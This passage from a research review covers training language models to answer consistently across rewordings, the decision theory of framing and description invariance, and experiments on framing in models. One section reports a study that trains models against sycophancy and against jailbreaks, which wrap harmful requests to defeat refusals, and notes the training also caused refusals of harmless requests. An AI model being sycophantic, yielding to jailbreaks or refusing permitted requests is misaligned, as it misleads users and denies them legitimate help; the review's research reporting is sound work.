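The two studies reached different conclusions about how to arrange the training data. In the paper, using a single template in each batch gave the most reliable worst-case gains, while in the thesis, shuffling all templates together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. In both, putting every version of an example into the same batch did worse. Picking one good template in advance isn't a substitute for using several, because the best template for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

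### PPCL: a penalty for different output distributions

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities under two phrasings move apart. Their method, PPCL, measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, this is

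JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/m(i)]

Take the earlier example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another. If the rest goes to "Lyon", the average distribution is 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.12. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical, and its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. The full loss is

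L = λ₁ × CE(original) + λ₂ × CE(reworded) + λ₃ × JS

where CE is the cross-entropy and the λs are weights.

Qiang and colleagues tested PPCL on requests to voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model had to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and the details (the time and date). They replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased whole requests and swapped in similar-sounding words to imitate speech-recognition errors. The table shows how much of the resulting drop in performance each kind of training recovered for LLaMA-7B, averaged over the three edits:

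| Added to ordinary training | Intent | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty only | 9% | 15% |
| Reworded requests with correct answers | 46% | 49% |
| Both (PPCL) | 59% | 69% |
| About ten times as many reworded requests, no penalty | 58% | 59% |

Most of the benefit came from training the model on reworded requests with their correct answers. The penalty alone did little, but adding it to this training worked about as well as, or better than, collecting ten times as many rewordings.

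### CoIN: similar hidden states for equivalent prompts

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the contrastive loss used for embeddings to a language model's hidden states. In the method, called CoIN, a positive pair has the same question and answer but two wordings of the instruction. A hard negative has the same instruction but a different question and answer. For example, two wordings of an instruction to judge the grammar of "The cat sat down" make a positive pair, and the original instruction with "The cat sit down" is a hard negative. The loss compares hidden states at the last token. CoIN adds it to the cross-entropy loss so that the model still learns to produce correct answers.

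The CoIN paper trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and tested it on ten language-understanding datasets, using new instructions for tasks the model had seen in training. CoIN's accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than that of a model trained on the same data without the contrastive term. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.4% with paraphrased instructions, and from 63.1% to 67.5% with instructions in which a program had swapped individual words.

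### When no template is best for every question

All these methods could fail if a wording that helps on one question hurts on another. Sadrieh measured how often this happens by comparing two gaps. The local gap is the difference between an example's best and worst scores across templates, averaged over examples. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. The interaction fraction is

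1 − global gap / local gap

In the earlier ten-question example, both wordings scored 70% but six answers flipped, so the local gap is 0.6, the global gap is 0 and the interaction fraction is 100%. If the second wording had got only questions 4–7 right, both gaps would be 0.3 and the interaction fraction would be zero, because the first wording would do at least as well on every question.

On average, 54% of the typical gap within an example didn't come from a fixed ranking of templates. This share ranged from 41% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-0.6B. On HellaSwag, where models choose the ending of a short passage, it was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example.

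A high fraction doesn't have to mean that certain phrasings suit certain questions. If a coin toss decided whether the model was right for each combination of question and template, each template would average about 50%, but almost every question would have both right and wrong answers, so the fraction would be close to 100%. Even with greedy decoding, a model can switch answers for no meaningful reason when their probabilities are close. Whatever the cause, choosing a better template can't remove this part of the variation.

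### Merging gradients by sign

Sadrieh's own methods change how a model learns from several templates at once. During training, the sign of a parameter's gradient determines whether the next step raises or lowers that parameter. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the examples in a batch, so opposing values partly cancel. Prompt-TIES, adapted from a technique for combining separately trained models, works as follows:

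1. Compute a separate gradient for each template, using the same examples.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and take the sign of the total.
4. Average only the values with that sign.

Suppose four templates give a parameter the values 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.2. If the second step removes the 0.1, the remaining values add up to 0.7. Because this total is positive, the method ignores −0.3 and averages 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.5. Prompt-DARE differs only in the second step, where it removes a random 20% of the values and enlarges the others to compensate.

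In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from different templates agreed moderately well in overall direction, with an average cosine of 0.54 between two templates. At least two templates had gradients of opposite sign on 57% of the parameters, which is roughly what this level of agreement would produce. If the gradient values followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between templates, at least two of five templates would disagree in sign on two thirds of the parameters. Averaging reduced the gradients' length by about a fifth, which is also consistent with the measured cosine, since averaging five equally long vectors with that cosine shortens them by 20%.

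Sadrieh compared the methods by the variance of each example's score across templates, averaged over the examples that a model got right at least once. Merging roughly halved this variance on the two small models but somewhat reduced accuracy on Llama3.2-1B. The lowest variance for a small model was 0.06, which, for answers scored as right or wrong, is the variance of an example that fails under one template in fifteen. Merging did not produce the highest scores on the worst template, so it mainly reduced variation within individual examples.

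Merging no longer performed best on the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. Sadrieh suggests that adapter updates lie in different subspaces, so combining them one parameter at a time doesn't work. This is a known problem when merging separately trained adapters, but it is a less convincing explanation here because all the gradients came from the same adapters at the same training step. The larger models also varied less to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Training a small model with adapters would help separate the effects of size and adapters.

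### Why the two penalties did not transfer

PPCL and CoIN both had their intended effects during training. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that PPCL gave both Llama models the most similar output distributions across templates on new examples of familiar tasks. On new tasks this advantage disappeared, and for Llama3.2-1B PPCL became the least consistent of the methods that used several templates. Those methods had already reduced the divergence on familiar tasks two- to fivefold compared with training on one template, so PPCL's penalty could reduce it only a little further.

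Part of CoIN's problem was that it applied its loss at the last token of the training text, when the model had already received the correct answer. There, CoIN separated different examples far better than any other method. The average cosine between versions of the same example exceeded the cosine between different examples by 0.74–0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for other methods. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and CoIN did worse than the best simple method on the Llama models.

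The training pairs may have allowed a shortcut. Positive pairs have the same answer and negatives have a different one, so a model can lower the loss by grouping hidden states by the answer it has just processed, without learning to match equivalent prompts that have not yet been answered.

Sadrieh also tried applying the contrastive loss at the end of the prompt. The difference in cosine at that position rose to 0.61 on both small models, but Rouge-L hardly changed on Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Variation across templates didn't improve on either model. Similar hidden states therefore don't seem to be enough to produce similar answers. They don't seem to be necessary either, since Aissi and colleagues found that a model can learn to behave similarly under several templates while its hidden states remain far apart.

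These results don't contradict the original studies, which tested the methods on tasks the models had seen in training. PPCL was an exception on Llama3.1-8B, where it was the best method in the thesis, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. Sadrieh used CoIN's published settings without tuning them, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Training models to ignore a user's opinion

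In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used consistency training to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs. They paired each multiple-choice question, called the clean prompt, with a version in which the user prefers a wrong answer, called the wrapped prompt. The two differ in content because the wrapped prompt includes an opinion, but they have the same correct answer.

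They tested two methods. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt, and then trains on that answer as the correct response to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) brings the hidden states for the wrapped prompt closer to those for the clean one. Its loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(clean, t, l)‖²

where t is a token position, l is a layer and h₀ is the hidden state in the original model. That target stays fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing how it processes the clean prompt. The loss covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

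The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, with its accuracy on the ordinary questions in brackets, both in per cent:

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
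| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

Even a model that ignored the user wouldn't reach 100%, because it would sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of ordinary questions wrong. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any one of them 13% of the time, so the ceiling is about 87%. Training closed about a third of the gap to that ceiling. When Irpan and colleagues replaced the model's hidden states at every layer of the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, the score reached 86%, so nearly all of the opinion's influence passed through the states they replaced.

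The gains for Gemini were small, and the gain from ACT was within the margin of error. The test was also easier than Sadrieh's in one respect, because the questions were new but the misleading cue was the same kind as in training.

BCT and ACT seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy even though the hidden states for the two prompts moved further apart.

Training a model to ignore part of a prompt can make it ignore too much and refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to stop the model refusing it. On one test, Gemini complied with 2.9% of such requests after training, down from 67.8%. But it also answered only 73.1% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.1%.

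### Asking several times and taking a vote

A user can ask a question in several phrasings and take the most common answer, without training the model further. If each of five phrasings has an independent 80% chance of producing the right answer, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If the vote is run twice, one result will be right and the other wrong on 11% of such questions, compared with 32% for two single answers. If each phrasing has only a 40% chance, however, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is less often than a single answer.

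*Mind Your Format* (2024) reports that combining five templates raised accuracy for every model tested and, in most setups, greatly reduced the variation caused by template choice. Simply counting votes across templates worked poorly on tasks with many possible labels, perhaps because the votes were split among too many of them.

Each extra vote requires more computation, as experiments that repeat a single prompt show. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), taking 16 votes instead of one raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics from 70.1% to 80.9%, but also raised the average number of tokens per question from 297 to 4,749. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only 3.3 points for a similar increase in tokens. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found small gains that soon levelled off in more capable models. Training requires a lot of computation at the start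 but adds none to later questions. One of Sadrieh's training runs on several templates took six to ten hours on one to four high-end chips.

More votes don't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less likely to answer correctly on most of the hard science problems it tested. Rewording the question could help if it leads to different mistakes, but phrasings that trigger the same misconception will produce the same wrong answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that correlated answers can turn extra votes into "a confident shared error".

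### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The same problem limits consistency training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between identical distributions is zero, so a model that wrongly answered "Lyon" with certainty under every wording would incur no penalty. PPCL and CoIN counter this by also training on correct answers. BCT trains the model on its own answer to the clean prompt, so it has no such check. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that BCT could make a model consistently unsafe, which is why they filtered their data for safe behaviour. Penalties derived from axioms of rational choice have a similar weakness, since coherent preferences can still be bad.

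Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer reworded prompts alike without using correct answers. They asked the model each question in 4 to 15 phrasings. If more than half produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer under every phrasing. A second loss term pulled the model's predictions for phrasings where it was less confident towards those where it was more confident. Across 11 datasets, the chance that two phrasings agreed rose by 11.6 points and F1, a measure of classification performance, rose by 8.9. Training on the majority answers alone produced gains of 11.7 and 8.4, so the second term added little. The model also improved on phrasings and datasets it hadn't trained on. Hejabi and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinary training on correct answers in several phrasings.

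The gains depended on the majority answer usually being right. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the original model's answers to reworded prompts agreed 85% of the time, but its F1 was only 11.5. Training raised agreement to 87% and lowered F1 to 10.0.

Gradient merging carries the same risk, even though it uses correct answers. Sadrieh examined six cause-and-effect questions that an ordinary multi-template model had answered especially inconsistently. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. Sadrieh's main measure of variation excludes questions that a model always gets wrong, so a question that goes from inconsistent to consistently wrong drops out of the average, which can make the model look more robust.

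## Why do coherent preferences depend on which descriptions count as the same?

When a model gives conflicting answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong, and an answer key shows which. Preferences usually have no answer key, so decision theorists mostly judge them by coherence, meaning whether a person's preferences fit together. Any test of coherence needs a rule for when two choices involve the same outcomes. Without that rule, nobody could tell whether a person had contradictory preferences or had faced different options.

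### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a coming outbreak with an expected death toll of 600 and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about lives lost:

| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
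| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

The two gambles are the same, and so are the two certain options if saving 200 of the 600 means that the other 400 die. A framing effect is a systematic change in choice that comes only from how the facts are described. Nobody saw both versions, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths.

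Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risks. People see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the two options would have equal value in both versions.

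Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), the economist Kenneth Arrow describes a study in which doctors chose between surgery and radiation for cancer. Among those who read survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with only 50% of those who read the corresponding death rates.

### An assumption that theories leave unstated

Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) ranked the main principles behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Many theorists had given up the weakest principle, that people should ignore any circumstance in which all their options lead to the same result. Some had also given up transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Dominance and description invariance seemed essential. Dominance is the principle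 that people should choose an option that is better in some circumstances and never worse. Description invariance is the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference."

One definition treats two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them that way. The person should then make the same choice under both, even without reflecting.

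Arrow calls the same requirement extensionality, a term from logic. A choice should depend on which options are available, not on how someone describes them. For example, a shopper with $100 can buy up to 50 loaves of bread at $2 each. Doubling both the shopper's money and the price changes the description but not the limit, so economists assume the shopper will buy the same amount.

The major formal theories build this requirement into the objects of preference. In Leonard Savage's theory, an act is a function that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. If the disease could take three equally likely forms, the two programmes might look like this:

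| | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 200 live | 200 live | 200 live |
| Gamble | 600 live | none live | none live |

The value of an act f is its expected utility,

EU(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

where P(s) is the probability of state s and u is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A function consists only of its inputs and outputs, so it has no place for the words "saved" or "die". But this works only if whoever fills in the table treats "200 live" and "400 die" as one outcome. If they enter two outcomes, u can give them different numbers and the theory will raise no objection.

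In Richard Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences among propositions. A simplified version treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Its value is the average value of those worlds, weighted by their probability given the proposition:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) V(w)

"Exactly 200 of the 600 will live" and "Exactly 400 of the 600 will die" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition and have the same value. The same holds here for any two logically equivalent sentences.

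Neither theory can therefore represent someone who prefers the certain option when it is described as saving 200 people, but prefers the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, as long as both descriptions count as the same outcome. These preferences violate a condition that must hold for either theory to apply.

### A money pump

One argument for invariance is that breaking it can cost money. Suppose a patient prefers surgery to radiation after reading survival rates, prefers radiation to surgery after reading death rates, and will pay $50 to switch to the preferred treatment. A dishonest clerk can then do the following:

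| Statistics the clerk shows | Patient's decision | Booking afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Radiation | $0 |
| Survival rates | Pays $50 to switch | Surgery | $50 |
| Death rates | Pays $50 to switch back | Radiation | $100 |

The patient has the original booking again and $100 less, and the clerk can repeat the trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the person finds acceptable one by one but that together produce a sure loss. Decision theorists more often use money pumps to defend transitivity, but here two options are enough because each has two descriptions.

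A patient can easily escape the pump. One who expects the second trade will see that the first $50 buys nothing lasting, and one who remembers the survival rates may refuse to switch back. Arrow also doubts that irrational people always lose their money to rational ones. The trades that would exploit them may not exist, or may take too long to pay off.

Tversky and Kahneman found a loss that needs neither a dishonest trader nor a series of trades. They asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time:

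- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most participants (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all chose the better pair. In a version with small real payoffs, 60% still chose the worse pair.

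These examples show that framing effects can cost people money, but they can't establish which descriptions are equivalent. The clerk's scheme produces a loss only if the patient's final booking is the same as the first. A stubborn patient could insist that "radiation, with no deaths during treatment" differs from "radiation, with 22 in 100 alive after five years" and is worth another $50. That would be absurd, since the treatment does the same to the body under either description. But this is a judgement about what matters in a treatment, and the money pump relies on it. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) similarly argues that money pumps support transitivity only if outcomes are treated as goods that people can exchange, and not distinguished more finely.

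### How finely to divide outcomes

Dividing outcomes too coarsely can make sensible preferences look incoherent. The philosopher John Broome imagines Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains just to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle:

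home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

where ≻ means "is preferred to". The circle disappears if "home" stands for two outcomes:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

But the same kind of redescription can make any circular preferences coherent. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who invests only for profit but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. If every outcome includes the list of alternatives or the exact wording of the offer, no outcome appears twice, and nobody's choices can violate transitivity. The students' answers to the disease problem would be coherent too, because "200 saved" and "400 die" would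 be separate outcomes with separate values.

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only when something about them could justify preferring one to the other. Maurice may count "home" as two outcomes because cowardice can make one of them worse. Herb must count "Fiat" as one outcome because he wants only profit, and the other shares on offer don't change what Fiat shares will earn.

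The usual objection is that this brings substantive judgements about value into a theory that was supposed to be purely formal. Broome welcomes this consequence in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, believe that no single preference can be irrational, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that break transitivity. Broome argues that if consistency rules nothing out until someone decides which differences justify a preference, then some single preferences must be irrational and moderate Humeanism fails.

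Filipović argues that Broome's principle is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice doesn't want to stay at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to climb one. It's unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split staying at home into two outcomes. To decide, we would need to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse in the relevant sense, which is close to asking whether Maurice's preference is rational.

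Other philosophers have looked for a test that relies only on the agent's own attitudes. James Dreier suggests asking Maurice to imagine a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice. If he would stay at home, his preferences are coherent. Another proposal is to describe each outcome in all the detail the agent cares about before checking for consistency. Filipović replies that Herb could pass both tests by sincerely caring about which shares appear side by side. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes undivided and accept that transitivity applies only in some areas of life.

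The reply is fair for Herb, but these tests can still show that someone's preferences are incoherent if that person doesn't care about the difference in question. Tversky and Kahneman say that people normally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, though they often don't know how to resolve a conflict once they notice it. Such people count "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome, so choosing differently in the two versions is incoherent by their own standards, without any outside judgement about value.

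### When the wording is evidence

Many framing experiments rely on the assumption that two logically equivalent descriptions tell people the same thing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this requires a stricter condition, information equivalence, which holds only if people can learn nothing relevant to their choice from which description the speaker uses.

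The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of research teams, which receive more funding when they are described by their success rate than by the matching failure rate. People are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them. Suppose that, among teams with the same record, half are strong and half are weak, and that speakers give the success rate for 80% of the strong teams and 40% of the weak ones. A listener who hears a success rate should then put the probability that the team is strong at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. After hearing a failure rate, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Giving more money to the team described by its success rate is sensible and doesn't break invariance, because the listener has different evidence in the two cases.

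In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who notice such hints are more affected by framing. In their first experiment, 597 people read either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. Both sentences say the groups are equal, but each treats the group it mentions second as the standard. Participants were asked which group was naturally better. Among those who didn't name the sentence as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first sentence and 35% after the second. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%.

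People who chose the group that the sentence treated as the standard had scored higher on a separate test of reading such hints (80% correct, compared with 70%). This supports the idea that framing effects come partly from a real skill. But readers can infer only what the writer believes, and that belief may be false.

This defence works less clearly for the disease problem, where Sher and McKenzie call it an open question whether the choice between "saved" and "die" conveys useful information. Another defence is that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". The wording allows this because the descriptions of the gambles give every possible result, while those of the certain options give only the survivors or only the dead. If readers expect the stated number to be 50 too low on average, they will expect the certain option to save 250 people in the first version, which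 is better than the gamble's average of 200. In the second version, they will expect it to leave 450 dead, which is worse than the gamble's average of 400. Even someone who cared only about the average number of lives saved could then reasonably choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

Holmes and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist David Mandel as part of the evidence that implied meaning explains some classic framing effects. But other psychologists have reported framing effects that persist even when the wording makes clear whether a number means "exactly" or "at least". The original cover story also presented the figures to students as an exact scientific estimate, which makes "at least 200" a less natural reading.

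Under all these defences, people should still treat the same problem in the same way. The only objection is that the two versions were not the same problem for the people who read them.

### When the agent knows the descriptions are equivalent

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and rejects invariance itself in some cases. He argues that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that it is one outcome. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon's preferences are

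following the goddess's will ≻ failing his fleet ≻ murdering his daughter

The first and last items are the same act, and he knows it. Bermúdez calls this pattern quasi-cyclical. He argues that reasons depend on how a person sees a situation, since duty to the goddess stands out under one description and duty to a daughter under the other. Someone who uses only one description will overlook some of the reasons. If it is rational to respond to the full complexity of a situation, the resulting conflicting preferences may be rational too.

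It does seem right that Agamemnon should consider both descriptions, but it is harder to justify two conflicting preferences on that basis. The sacrifice is both obedience and murder, so he could compare an act with both features to the alternative of failing his fleet. If he can't decide, a simpler explanation is that his preferences are incomplete, meaning he ranks neither option above the other. The conflicting preferences also can't guide him, because he must either perform the sacrifice or refuse.

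Bermúdez also applies the idea to self-control. A person may prefer an extra drink tonight to a clear head tomorrow, but prefer "having resisted temptation" to the drink. Thinking of the clear head as having resisted temptation can help the person refuse. But the second description seems to add something the person values, such as pride or evidence of willpower. By Broome's principle, the two descriptions could therefore pick out different outcomes, in which case the preferences need not break invariance.

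Bermúdez's argument doesn't justify most answers to the disease problem either. He accepts that people in such experiments usually fail to notice that the options are equivalent, and tend to retract their answers when someone points this out.

### Equivalences that nobody can see

Logical equivalence seems to be the firmest ground for treating two descriptions as the same, but requiring agents to recognize it every time demands too much of them. Consider a ticket that pays $10 if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even. The digit is fixed, so the ticket is mathematically equivalent either to $10 or to nothing. In Jeffrey's theory, its condition is true in every possible world or in none, so its probability must be 1 or 0. Yet nobody can compute the digit, and $5 is a sensible price. It would be odd to call someone irrational for valuing the ticket at $5 and a plain $10 note at $10, even though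 the two may be equivalent.

Theories of information have the same difficulty. Sequoiah-Grayson (2006), in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations*, notes that the classical theory gives logically equivalent sentences the same information content, so no logical truth contains any information, even one that took years to prove. The theory's originators allowed for a separate notion of psychological information, under which a logical truth could tell someone something new.

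A more realistic requirement is that agents treat descriptions as the same when they can see the equivalence with reasonable effort. Tversky and Kahneman accept that the effort of looking for other frames sometimes justifies acting on the first one that comes to mind. This excuses the buyer of the π ticket, but it is a weak excuse in the disease problem, where one subtraction shows the equivalence.

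An agent who sees the equivalence must still decide which preference to keep. It can guarantee invariance by translating every problem into a standard form before choosing. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people do something like this when they understand language, since listeners often forget whether a sentence was active or passive, but that people don't do it when they make choices. Different standard forms can lead to different choices, each of them coherent. With the square-root values from earlier, someone who always counted lives saved would choose the certain option in both versions of the disease problem, and someone who always counted deaths would choose the gamble in both.

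Choosing between two descriptions takes a judgement about what matters. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" That may help people choose for themselves, but it is a poor guide for an official whose decision affects the lives of others. Thinking about future feelings also shows that wording can change the outcome itself. If a patient who reads death rates is more afraid during months of treatment than one who reads survival rates, the two descriptions have led to different experiences, and a patient can coherently prefer one to the other.

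## Do models choose differently when a choice is reworded or reordered?

Language models often choose differently when a choice with no correct answer is reworded, and sometimes when only the order of the options changes. But in many of the experiments, the two descriptions differ in more than wording, so choosing differently isn't always incoherent.

### A vote on survival

The largest reversal comes from Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, who gave 82 models a dilemma in which people vote for option A or option B. They wrote two versions, which in paraphrase are:

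- Personal version: every living human has to vote. You survive if you vote for A. If you vote for B, you die unless at least half of all people do the same.
- Group version: if A gets more than half the votes, the people who voted for B die. If B gets more than half, nobody dies.

Both versions add that everyone will see the results, and ask what the model would choose if it were a living person. Each model answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the personal version and 68.8% of responses to the group version. These are the figures for six of the 11 model families:

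| Family | Models | Chose B, personal version | Chose B, group version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

The percentages count refusals as not choosing B, which understates the change for Claude. Whenever a Claude model named an option, it chose A in the personal version and B in the group version.

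Wang and Zhang present the two versions as logically equivalent. They nearly are, because if everyone has to vote, A gets more than half the votes exactly when B gets less than half. But readers have to infer from the personal version that B voters live if B gets enough votes, and from the group version that A voters live if A wins. The group version also leaves out who is voting and what happens in an exact tie. These gaps seem too small to explain a 64-point difference.

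A more serious problem is that the best choice depends on how other people vote. A voter who chooses A always survives, and if everyone chose A, nobody would die. The only reason to choose B is to protect other people who choose it. That makes sense if the voter expects B to get close to half the votes, but if B gets only 5%, the voter dies without saving anyone. Voters who assume that everyone has read the same text can use its wording to help predict how the others will vote. Among responses that named an option, B got 5% of the votes in the personal version and 77% in the group version, so a model that predicted the other models' votes could reasonably have chosen differently in the two versions. The experiment can't show whether any model reasoned this way.

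Models that reasoned before answering were less affected. When models produced a visible reasoning trace, they chose B 0.3% of the time in the personal version and 25.4% in the group version, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% without one. Different models produced the two sets of responses, so reasoning may not be the cause.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer directly on choices between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as gains or losses, as in the disease problem. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards with more information. This reduced the framing effect in most models. But across 18 combinations of model and card limit, the effect was reliably under 10 percentage points in only two. It remained in ten, and the results for the other six were inconclusive. The paper cites a study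 by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

### Opinions in other words

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions about subjects such as education and public policy. Each question had five paraphrases, and the models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now old.

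The main measure was the share of a question's paraphrases that received the most common answer. It averaged about 90% for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, and somewhat less for the other two. An average of 90% is less stable than it sounds. Choosing "Yes" or "No" by coin toss for each paraphrase would average 69%, because at least three of any five tosses must match. At 90%, there is one answer that differs from the most common one for every two questions. If no question received all three answers, rewording changed the answer at least once for between a quarter and a half of the questions.

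Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, separates the models more clearly. It was 0.64–0.67 between the original questions and their paraphrases for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama. A model can answer a question and its paraphrase the same way 90% of the time and still have a kappa of 0.31 if it gives one particular answer to about 92% of all questions. GPT-3.5 and Llama may have done something like this, since they gave the same answer as each other on 93% of prompts.

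Some of the changes in answers may have been reasonable, because a paraphrase can ask something different from the original. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases ask whether governments should abolish tuition fees and whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". That last phrase could include living costs, and someone could support free tuition without wanting the state to pay students' rent. One author checked the paraphrases, without a second annotator.

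*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) reports that many models said "Yes" more often when the question contained an expression that seeks agreement. They had particular trouble when a word was replaced with its antonym. For example, a model that says "Yes" when asked if a rule is fair should say "No" when asked if it is unfair, so a general tendency to say "Yes" leads to contradictions.

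### Stated principles and particular cases

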